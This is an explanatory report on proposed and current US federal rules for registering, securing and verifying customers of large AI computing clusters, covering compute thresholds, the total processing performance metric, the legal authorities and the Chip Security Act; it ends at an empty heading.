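# Federal reporting and security requirements for large AI computing clusters

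## Chips, clusters and training runs

The US federal government has proposed or issued rules, some since revoked, that impose legal duties on companies with large clusters of the chips used to build AI models. Depending on the rule, a company would have to tell the government that it has such a cluster, protect it against intruders, or find out who is using it for very large computations. Most of these rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys industry. The rules apply only above size thresholds, which are stated in units of computing that are easy to confuse, so this section describes the hardware first.

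### From one chip to a cluster

Today's AI models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Running one means multiplying the input by those weights and adding up the products, layer after layer. A general-purpose processor can do this, but much of its circuitry is for handling varied instructions in quick succession. An AI chip uses most of that space for thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply and add at the same time. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip now commonly used as a yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An operation is one arithmetic step. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) follows the usual industry convention of counting a multiplication and its addition as two operations.

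A training run is the computation by which a model learns from data. The chips process a batch of examples, compare the model's predictions with the right answers, calculate which way to adjust each weight, and make the adjustments. They repeat this with new batches many thousands of times. In 2024, BIS defined training broadly to include both the long first run and later rounds of adjustment, such as those that use human ratings to steer a model's behavior.

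One chip cannot train a large model in any useful time. The 2024 proposal set the reporting threshold for a training run at 10^26 operations, which would take a single H100 working at 40% of its top speed nearly 8,000 years. One chip also has too little memory. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, while an H100 typically has 80. The weights alone would fill 25 chips, and training needs several times more memory than that. Developers therefore give different chips different training examples or different parts of the model, and usually both. By early 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described data centers with tens of thousands of AI chips as the normal setting for advanced models.

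Dividing the work among chips creates network traffic, because chips that process different examples compute different corrections to the same weights and must combine them before the next step can begin. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 1,600 gigabits. A link that carries 300 gigabits per second moves it in a little over five seconds, while a 1-gigabit office connection takes almost 27 minutes. The exchange recurs at every step, so ten thousand chips on slow connections would be idle most of the time. Engineers can compress the traffic or overlap it with calculation, but they cannot eliminate it.

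This is why a legal definition of a cluster has to mention the network. The 2024 proposal covered a set of machines "transitively connected" by data center networking of more than 300 gigabits per second. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even if no line connects them directly. Under that wording, two halls of chips joined only by a slower line would be two clusters, however many chips each held. BIS's export rule of November 2026 instead adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

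### Chips, speed and work

Discussions of AI policy often confuse three quantities: the number of chips, the speed of the cluster and the total work of a training run. In a pumping station, these would be the number of pumps, the liters moved per second and the volume of water moved in a month. Speed and total work are easy to confuse in computing because their abbreviations are nearly identical. FLOPS usually stands for floating-point operations per second, a speed, and FLOPs for floating-point operations, an amount of work.

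The number of chips is the easiest of the three measures to picture but the least informative on its own, since a new chip may do the work of several old ones. Speed, in operations per second (OP/s), describes how fast the equipment could work, and an owner can calculate it from the specification sheets before switching the machines on. Total work, in operations, describes a particular computation and depends on how fast the cluster is, how well the developer uses it and how long the run lasts.

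The 2024 proposal used both of the latter measures. It set 10^20 OP/s as the mark for a cluster and 10^26 operations as the mark for a training run, and a short sum connects them. No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for weeks on end, because chips wait for data, wait for one another and break down. Suppose that the developer gets 40% of the peak:

10^26 operations ÷ (0.4 × 10^20 operations per second) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

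A cluster just at the proposed threshold for clusters could complete a training run at the proposed threshold for runs in about a month, assuming it operates at 40% of full speed. At full speed the run would take less than 12 days, and at 20% it would take 58 days.

A rule based on a cluster's capacity and a rule based on training runs each miss cases that the other would cover. A cluster one-tenth as fast as the one in the calculation above would be well under the cluster threshold, but it would still reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days at the same rate of use. A cluster far above the threshold might never train a large model, because its owner might use it for inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests.

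### Precision

A chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it handles. Computers store numbers in bits, and more bits allow finer distinctions. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip that supports them typically performs about twice as many operations per second each time the length halves. The H100 manages roughly 10^15 OP/s with 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers, and some newer chips also support 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers cause more rounding error, but neural networks tolerate a surprising amount of it. Developers commonly mix lengths within one training run, keeping longer numbers for the steps that are most sensitive to rounding. They have used 4-bit numbers mostly to run finished models, though some have tried training with them too.

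The number of chips needed to reach a threshold in operations per second (OP/s) depends on the bit length used. About 100,000 H100s reach 10^20 OP/s with 16-bit numbers, and about 50,000 reach it with 8-bit numbers. The 2024 proposal asked for the theoretical maximum "for AI training" and gave no bit length, so an owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued that the cluster was either above or below 10^20 OP/s.

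### Three duties and who carries them

Registration requires a cluster's owner to tell the government that the cluster exists, where it is, how large it is and who owns it. The 2024 proposal applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a large enough cluster who was a US citizen or permanent resident, an organization under US law (foreign branches included) or a person located in the United States. Owners do not have to report what the machines are doing, and a large enough cluster would count even if its chips were idle.

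Security is a duty to protect the chips, the building and above all the model weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. This duty is harder to assign to a single party, because the developer owns the weights and decides which employees can reach them, but while a model trains or runs, the weights sit on machines that may belong to another company, in its building and on its network. Heim and colleagues therefore give part of the duty to the companies that supply computing. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have asked developers what physical and digital protections they had, without prescribing any. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, went further and set security requirements for storing advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*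 (2025) reports. BIS later said that it would not enforce that rule.

Customer verification, also known as know-your-customer or KYC, requires a provider that rents out computing to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer. Banks have long had similar duties under the rules against money laundering. Verification matters because many AI developers rent their computing, so the government may know who owns a cluster without knowing who is training a model on it. Developers often rent because a large data center costs a great deal before it earns anything, and big operators run data centers more cheaply than small ones, as Heim and colleagues explain.

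If a start-up trained a large model on a cloud company's cluster, the cloud company would register the cluster, verify the start-up's identity, and secure the building and machines. The start-up would control access to its model weights. Under the 2024 proposal, it would also have had to report the training run, a requirement separate from registering the cluster.

Companies often combine these roles. Google develops models, owns clusters and rents out computing, while Meta builds large clusters mainly for its own use. When a company uses its own cluster, it has no outside customer to verify. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not escape oversight by classing its use as internal, so they count it as a provider. A law that excluded these companies would miss some of the largest clusters.

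### The statutes behind the duties

An agency needs a statute before it can impose any of this, and three of them matter:

- The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the President broad powers over domestic industry in the interest of national defense, including the power to demand reports and records from companies.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President restrict or regulate transactions with a foreign element after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad.
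- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to control the export of sensitive goods, software and technology, and their onward transfer in other countries.

The last two mainly concern foreign activity and don't ordinarily cover a cluster in Ohio with an American owner and American customers. That leaves the DPA as the natural basis for a domestic register. BIS relied on it in 2024, citing a section that lets the government require information from any person for studies of the country's industrial base.

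That basis is old but could lapse, because most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections that do not expire, and the power to demand information is not among them. Congress has recently renewed the Act for short periods. One extension ran to January 30, 2026, and by August the expiry date was September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The DPA Modernization Act would extend the DPA to 2031, and a House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April.

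The Act currently depends on a stopgap budget law. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that the law, signed on September 3, funds the government through December 11 and extends expiring authorities for "defense production", presumably to the same date. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no replacement by the end of November. If the authorities lapsed, the government would lose the most natural legal basis for a domestic register.

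### The law in December 2026

No general federal duty to report a domestic AI cluster appears to be in force. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the 2024 proposal in January 2025, and members of Congress are still only proposing that data centers disclose basic facts about themselves. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes a bill that covers ownership, and *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes one that covers environmental footprint. The duties now in force concern computing abroad. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) summarizes an export rule that, since November 19, has required companies to get a license to send advanced chips to data centers anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned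 companies. BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how those data centers check their customers.

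## Why a government would register large clusters

Between March and September 2023, two witnesses from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that has long worked on national security, asked Congress to have the government track large AI clusters. Jason Matheny, RAND's president at the time, did so three times and his colleague Jeff Alstott once. Both had worked on technology and security in the White House. Their statements are short lists of recommendations with little supporting argument, but together they include all three duties: registration, security and customer verification.

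### The RAND proposals

In his first and vaguest statement, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) suggested treating AI computing hardware as critical infrastructure and asked senators to consider requirements for tracking where the hardware goes and what people use it for. He did not specify a cluster size.

In his April testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he recommended using the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they built or supplied a large cluster, carried out a large training run, or produced or released a large model. His examples of "large" were a cluster with more than 1,000 AI chips, a training run of more than 10^27 bit operations, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (another word for weights).

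For security and customer screening, he instead proposed conditions on Defense Department contracts, which would not have applied to companies that sold nothing to the department. Cloud companies that sold computing to the department would have to screen all their customers before those customers trained large models. AI developers with defense contracts would also have to screen customers, and would have to protect their models against theft. He described that protection as a way to keep competitors from stealing American technology, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

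In June, Matheny gave a House committee nearly the same list. His testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), extends the contract conditions to federal contracts in general and gives 10^26 operations as its example for a training run. The change from April is smaller than it looks, because the April figure comes to about 6 × 10^25 operations if an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations.

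*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) proposes applying all three duties directly to large clusters instead of through contracts. Owners of clusters with, for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips would have to report them, secure them adequately and run customer checks on anyone doing a very large computation that might be a training run.

Neither man explained his chip figure. At 40% of top speed, 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight years to perform 10^26 operations, while 10,000 would need about 290 days. Matheny's example for clusters would therefore cover many that could not realistically complete a training run as large as the one in his other example.

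Matheny told the April hearing that he worried most about new cyber and biological weapons for which there are no reliable defenses, and that the most likely source was a model stolen from the United States or built with American chips. He also warned that AI lacks the "conventional intelligence signatures" that distinguish harmless from malicious use. An intelligence agency can recognize a missile test from a distance, but a computer designing a vaccine looks much like one designing a pathogen. This helps explain the interest in hardware, which is easier to see.

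### The argument for a register

The case for registration depends on four claims:

1. The most capable AI models need large concentrations of chips.
2. Such clusters are few, and a government can find them.
3. Knowing about them lets the government do something useful.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) supplies much of the reasoning, especially for the first two. Its 19 authors come from universities, policy institutes and the AI developer OpenAI. They compare computing with the other inputs to a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find computing the easiest for a government to work with. Officials can detect large clusters and count the chips, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and only a few companies make the advanced ones.

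Algorithms are much harder to control than computing hardware, because anyone can copy a published one at no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, two veterans of nuclear policy, argued in 2023 that AI as a whole is hard to control because its main advances happen in people's minds and in laboratories, whereas inspectors could count nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues quote them and largely agree about ideas and finished models, but respond that training a leading model still takes a building full of machines, which an inspector can visit.

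### Do capable models need large clusters?

Sastry and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, and developers have kept paying for it because it has kept producing better models. Researchers have also found that when they increase a model's size, training data and computing together, its average error falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by roughly the same proportion.

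These "scaling laws" predict a model's general performance better than they predict any single skill. A model may fail at a task almost every time while a somewhat larger one succeeds, though some researchers attribute part of that jump to all-or-nothing scoring. If a government learned of a cluster ten times as large as any previous one, it could expect a more capable model to follow, but it could not infer whether that model would be good at designing viruses.

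Sastry and colleagues think that regulating how people use finished models, as governments do with most products, would come too late for the most severe risks. A dangerous model is easiest to notice during training, which takes thousands of chips. One copy of the finished model may run on a few dozen, and anyone who has stolen the weights can run copies where no regulator will notice. Alstott made a similar point about models that developers publish in full online, whose spread "essentially cannot be stopped" afterward.

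One objection to registering large clusters is that developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing, so an ability that takes a giant cluster today may take a modest one in a few years. Some specialized models may never need a giant cluster. Sastry and colleagues concede that computing is a reasonable guide to risk for the most advanced general-purpose models but not for some specialized ones. If someone trained a dangerous biology model on 200 chips, even a register with Matheny's 1,000-chip threshold would miss it.

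Part of their reply is that a general ability usually appears first on the largest clusters and later on smaller ones. In the meantime, people with more computing power can build defenses, such as software that finds and repairs the weaknesses a later attacker would exploit. This delay is a good reason to use a register for early warning, but a much weaker reason to expect a register to keep the technology from spreading. It doesn't help against a dangerous ability that first appears in a small model.

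### Finding clusters that nobody reports

A duty to register works best if owners think the government would notice an omission. Large clusters are hard to conceal because they use so much electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud division needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, since each eight-chip machine draws 10.2 kilowatts. At the same rate, the 100,000 H100s that would meet the 2024 proposal's threshold with 16-bit numbers need about 128 megawatts, a large industrial load. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 1.3 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary commercial customer.

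Power contracts are a good clue to the largest clusters but not to small ones. A company has to arrange power and obtain permits well before the chips arrive, so officials could compare those records with the register and question any large electricity customer missing from it. An owner who generated electricity on site would not appear in the utility's records in the same way, although large generators usually need their own permits.

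Satellite images show data center buildings, which can cover several football fields, and the cooling equipment around them, but not the machines inside. Most large data centers hold mainly general-purpose machines, so an analyst working from images alone would flag many buildings with few AI chips. An owner could also hide a cluster underground or inside a factory. Underground data centers exist, but Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer in one when they wrote, and they expect that hiding one would add a lot to the cost.

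Officials could also track chips through sales records. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-center graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. If manufacturers and resellers had to report every transfer, officials could keep a ledger of who holds how many chips. A unique identifier on each chip would let inspectors check the ledger against the actual machines. A buyer could hardly avoid the ledger by having chips made in secret, because an advanced chip factory is very hard to build. Some companies design chips for their own data centers and never sell them, but those chips would still appear in the factory's records.

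Sales records are a weak way to track chips after the first sale. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys more than 3,000 chips, enough for three clusters of Matheny's example size. These are allegations and second-hand reports about exports, where smugglers have a strong motive, but they suggest that sales records alone would not be enough to find a cluster of a few thousand chips.

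Some of the best information may come from the employees and contractors who buy, install and repair the chips. Rounds's bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people to report illegal chip exports. BIS would have 120 days after enactment to open a secure channel for tips, and informants whose original information led to successful enforcement could receive 10 to 30% of the fines, Mangalorean reports. Employers could not lawfully dismiss or harass them for reporting. The Senate passed the bill and sent it to the House. The bill would not reward people for reporting secret clusters in the United States, but Congress could attach similar rewards to a registration law.

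Finally, officials could check the location of the chips themselves. In one common design, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key held in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer.

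A check of this kind could show that a chip sold to a buyer in Ohio is not in Shanghai, but not whether 5,000 chips in Ohio are in one hall or ten. A register of clusters would need that information, and an inspector would have to visit the site or examine the network to get it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks or something similar for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of it in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for the advanced chips that the bill covers when companies export them or move them within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification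 of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion.

The word "mechanism" could cover several kinds of checks. Commerce could require chips that answer location signals, but it could also accept inspections of the buyer's site or statements from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These differ greatly in strength, and a company's statement is only as reliable as the company is honest.

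Operators may also be able to evade inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and does not require surprise ones. An operator who knew the date could move smuggled chips out before the auditors came. Nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice to prevent this kind of evasion. Inspections under a domestic register would have the same weakness, although a working cluster of 100,000 chips would be much harder to move than a few crates of them.

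Industry has given mixed signals about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement them. According to Newsroom America's report on the interview, Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral, but it is specific, and the association did not claim that the requirements were definitely infeasible.

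As of early December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had just agreed to include it in the annual defense authorization bill, the last approval it needed for inclusion. Its chances look good because Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for half a century, but a year earlier Nvidia and the White House got a different chip bill removed from the same annual legislation.

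The Chip Security Act covers chips that go abroad, so it would not create a register of American clusters even if it passed. It matters to a domestic register mainly because manufacturers that built location checks into exported chips could presumably also build them into chips sold in the United States.

### What the government could do with the information

A complete government list of large clusters, with the address, size and owner of each, would be more useful for some purposes than for others.

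| Purpose | What the register would supply | What else the government would need |
|---|---|---|
| Warning owners about an attack | A contact for each cluster | Intelligence about the attackers |
| Checking compliance with export controls | The declared number of chips at each site | Sales records, inspections and customers' identities |
| Responding to an emergency | The location and owner of machines that might be involved | A way to trace a model to its machines, and legal power to intervene |
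| Planning for industry and electricity | Computing capacity by region and owner | Companies' construction plans |
| Verifying an international agreement | A declared starting point | The agreement itself, and inspectors whom other countries trust |

Warning owners is the least ambitious of these purposes. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign group was breaking into AI data centers through a particular flaw, officials could use the register to contact every owner the same day. They would only have to agree that the machines are worth protecting, even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The register would help most with newer and less familiar companies, since the largest operators are well known and probably already have contacts in government.

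Sastry and colleagues compare responding to an AI emergency with shutting down an illegal website. The people behind a site that sells drugs are often anonymous, so the authorities go to the hosting company to have the servers shut down. If investigators could trace harmful output to a particular model, they could ask the computing provider to stop the model and identify the customer responsible. A register would narrow the search if the model needed a large cluster, but it would be of little use against a stolen model running on a few dozen chips.

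*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that American providers identify their customers, partly to close gaps in export controls and partly to warn the government of sudden advances in AI. A list of cluster owners cannot give that warning well, because a cluster may change customers without changing size.

International verification is the most distant use of registration. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure for the United States to build more missiles. Countries that could check each other's computing might avoid a similar mistake, though they note that in some circumstances more information could intensify a race. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further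 and proposes a system that could halt the largest training runs worldwide, using chip registries and customer checks to help verify the halt. One of its authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The system would still need political agreement, and some parts of it would need new hardware.

A skeptic could accept everything in the table and still expect the reports to go unread. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that location and ownership "can only tell a regulator so much" about use. Heim and colleagues add that companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report, and that neither the 2023 executive order nor the European Union's proposed AI law had developed practical ways to conduct random spot checks.

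The usual reason for registering large clusters is that it makes other measures possible. A regulator can't inspect a cluster or question its owner about customers without knowing that the cluster exists. Much of the benefit therefore depends on measures that Congress might never adopt. With a register alone, the government could pass on warnings and improve its planning, but it could do little about export violations or emergencies.

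### Costs and risks

Most owners would have little paperwork, because they already know how many chips they have bought. The more serious concern is what other people might do with the information.

A central register would attract spies. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with reports from every leading company would have an unmatched view of the state of the art, which both rival firms and foreign governments would want. Sensitive knowledge could also get out without a break-in, if an official left for a job at one of the companies. If the reports explained how a developer had achieved an advance, a leak could help competitors repeat it, which would defeat part of the register's purpose.

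The harm from a stolen register would depend on what the government collects. A foreign intelligence service can already learn a good deal about the largest sites from satellite images, permits and company announcements, so an official list of their addresses would add less than a file describing the training runs inside. The list would also be less useful to the American government, which can look at the same images. The register becomes more useful, and more worth stealing, as it covers smaller clusters or includes details that outsiders cannot see. BIS could limit the damage from a theft by collecting no more than each purpose requires and by storing technical details separately from names and addresses.

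Companies might also move their work abroad, which is why Heim and colleagues think oversight of computing providers needs wide international adoption. Registration alone seems unlikely to drive away a company that has already found the land, power and money for a large data center in the United States. Strict security rules or intrusive customer checks would give it a stronger reason to build the next one elsewhere.

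The deepest disagreement is about state power over private computing. Critics connect a register with later controls, and they have reason to. A government that knows where the large clusters are can control them more easily, and several supporters of registration want it to be able to. Matheny proposed reporting in the same list as export licenses for chips that someone could slow down remotely, and research on controls inside chips that would prevent the development of large models without safeguards. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a means to stop training altogether.

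Sastry and colleagues examine how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse chip tracking, and they recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, protect privacy, review their controls periodically and provide legal safeguards. They also point out that governments already collect similar information about other activities. An American business that receives more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction must report it to the tax authorities, and few people regard that as government control of commerce.

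The comparison works for a rule that covers a few dozen companies and requires only basic facts. It works less well if the threshold is low enough to include universities and small firms, or if officials can use the reports to decide who may train a model. Congress could forbid that use in the statute that creates the register, but a later Congress could lift the ban, and the list would already exist.

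## How the size of a cluster is measured

A register could cover a few dozen companies or extend to universities and small firms, depending on its threshold and how the government measures a cluster. A rule needs a unit of size and a way to decide which machines belong together, for example whether two neighboring buildings are one cluster or two. Federal rules have changed both the unit and the way of grouping machines since 2023.

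### Chips and peak speed

Matheny and Alstott counted chips in their examples of a large cluster, but chip speeds vary widely between generations. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second (OP/s) on 16-bit numbers. The H100 performs about 990 trillion, and the later B200 about 2,250 trillion. A rule covering clusters of more than 10,000 chips would include a cluster of 10,001 A100s but not one of 9,999 B200s, which would be about seven times as fast. The rule would also need to define "chip", because a B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package.

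A threshold in operations per second avoids this problem. The October 2023 executive order and the 2024 proposal that followed it both used 10^20 OP/s. To find out how many chips that is, an owner divides it by the peak speed of one chip. For the H100 with 16-bit numbers:

10^20 OP/s ÷ (9.895 × 10^14 OP/s per chip) ≈ 101,000 chips

Each H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so about 50,500 are enough to reach the threshold. The range is wider for newer chips such as the B200, which also handles 4-bit numbers, at 9,000 trillion OP/s. A cluster could reach the threshold with 44,400 B200s at 16-bit, 22,200 at 8-bit or 11,100 at 4-bit.

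The words "for AI training" in the 2024 proposal might rule out number formats that developers use only to run finished models. But owners would still have had to decide which formats those were, and that list would have changed as developers learned to train with shorter formats.

### Sparsity

BIS did settle one ambiguity in 2024. Its notice in the Federal Register specified speed "without sparsity", a clause that the executive order lacked.

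Sparsity means that many of a model's weights are zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can save time by skipping those multiplications. Since the A100, Nvidia has built its AI chips to skip them for one pattern, in which two of every four neighboring weights are zero. The chip stores the other two weights and their positions, does half the multiplications and finishes in as little as half the time.

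Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications in its data sheets as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the listed speed. The H100's advertised 16-bit speed is 1,979 trillion OP/s with sparsity, and half that without. Developers can add the pattern to a finished model by setting the two smallest weights in each group of four to zero, then training a little more to recover the lost accuracy. They rarely use the pattern for a whole training run, because the weights keep changing and it is hard to know early on which ones the model can do without.

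An owner who used the figures with sparsity would need only 50,500 H100s to reach 10^20 OP/s with 16-bit numbers, and about 25,300 with 8-bit numbers. The clause therefore narrows the threshold's possible range from 25,300–101,000 H100s to 50,500–101,000. It also helps prevent owners from confusing the H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity and its 8-bit speed without sparsity, which are the same number.

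### Total processing performance

Export controls use a unit that deals with most of the remaining ambiguity. Total processing performance (TPP) is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the numbers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication with its addition, so doubling the rate gives the ordinary count of operations. With the rate in trillions per second, the formula is:

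TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

The H100 performs about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers:

- 16-bit: 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832
- 8-bit: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The two results agree because the speed doubles when the length halves. Matheny's "bit operations" measure the total work of a training run in the same way. These figures exclude sparsity, as the export rules require.

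If BIS had written the 2024 threshold in TPP, it would have had to choose between 1.6 billion, which matches 10^20 OP/s with 16-bit numbers, and 800 million, which matches it with 8-bit numbers. The choice would still have been arbitrary, but BIS would have made it once for everyone. An owner of 30,000 B200s, which total 1.08 billion TPP, would then have known whether they exceeded the threshold.

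| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillion OP/s | Chips for 10^20 OP/s, 16-bit | Chips for 10^20 OP/s, 8-bit | TPP | Chips to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 320,500 | 160,300 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 101,100 | 50,500 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 54,000 | 223 |

All the speeds in the table exclude sparsity. The A100 handles 8-bit numbers only as integers, which developers seldom use for training, but the 2024 proposal counted integer operations too. The TPP figures for the other three chips are National Law Review's estimates.

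The B300, a later Blackwell chip, shows a weakness of TPP. Nvidia raised only its 4-bit speed, to about 13,500 trillion OP/s, so it is no faster than the B200 on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. When different bit lengths give different results, the export rules use the highest, which gives the B300 a TPP of about 54,000 (13,500 × 4). Replacing B200s with B300s would therefore raise a cluster's TPP by half without increasing arithmetic speed for a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers.

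TPP also doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads from it about 40% faster. The extra capacity and speed help a lot in running a trained model, because the chip can spend more time fetching weights than multiplying them.

TPP also leaves out the network. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Ohio State University researchers said in a conference discussion that chips' computing performance is growing faster than their ability to communicate. A cluster with twice the TPP may therefore do less than twice the useful work. Regulators can still defend using peak speed, because an owner and an inspector can both look it up, whereas actual performance depends on the model and the software.

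### Adding up a mixed cluster

Many owners have several generations of chips. They can measure a mixed cluster in H100-equivalents by adding up the TPP of all its chips and dividing the total by 15,832.

A company with 40,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s and 10,000 B200s has 60,000 chips and a total of about 718 million TPP, or roughly 45,000 H100-equivalents. With 16-bit numbers, the chips can perform 4.5 × 10^19 OP/s, less than half of the 2024 threshold. If the company replaced its A100s with the same number of B200s, it would reach 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s and cross the threshold, but its status under a rule based on chip count would not change.

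BIS's export rule of November 2026 uses a sum of this kind, called "aggregate TPP". Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as the total for all covered chips or equipment in a group. "Covered" presumably excludes chips too slow to fall under the export controls. A data center with many slower chips could then have much more computing power than its aggregate TPP reflects.

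### How much is 12 million TPP?

The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. They would require 95 eight-chip servers. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and according to National Law Review, five racks of B200s or four of B300s would be enough.

The 2024 proposal set a far higher threshold, 10^20 OP/s. With 16-bit numbers, that is 1.6 billion TPP, about 133 times as much as 12 million. With 8-bit numbers, it is about 67 times as much.

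The difference between the two thresholds is less significant than it looks, because they apply to different things. The 2024 proposal counted a whole cluster, whoever was using it. The 2026 rule counts only the computing that a foreign data center provides to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center with 100,000 H100s would be below the threshold if it provided 700 of them to such companies, while one with 800 would be above it if it provided them all. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, which suggests that BIS would add their shares together. Twelve Chinese-owned customers with 100 H100s each would then have a combined total of about 19 million TPP, which is above the threshold.

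TPP also does not account for time. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for an afternoon has the same TPP as one that rents them for a year, but the second can do about 2,000 times as much computing. A rule meant to limit total computing would have to count hours of use as well as chips.

BIS has used other measures for foreign data centers. The AI Diffusion Rule let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, which the White House described as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs". Dividing the limit by the H100's TPP gives almost exactly that number. In May 2025, BIS guidance used electricity instead and advised exporters to scrutinize data centers above 10 megawatts more closely, according to the National Law Review.

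Sastry and colleagues used a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine. At that rate, 10 megawatts would run about 7,800 H100s, not counting power for cooling. Those chips would total around 124 million TPP, ten times the new threshold. An exporter can often find out how much power a building has more easily than what is inside it, but the same 10 megawatts can run more computing with each generation of chips.

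### Three definitions of a cluster

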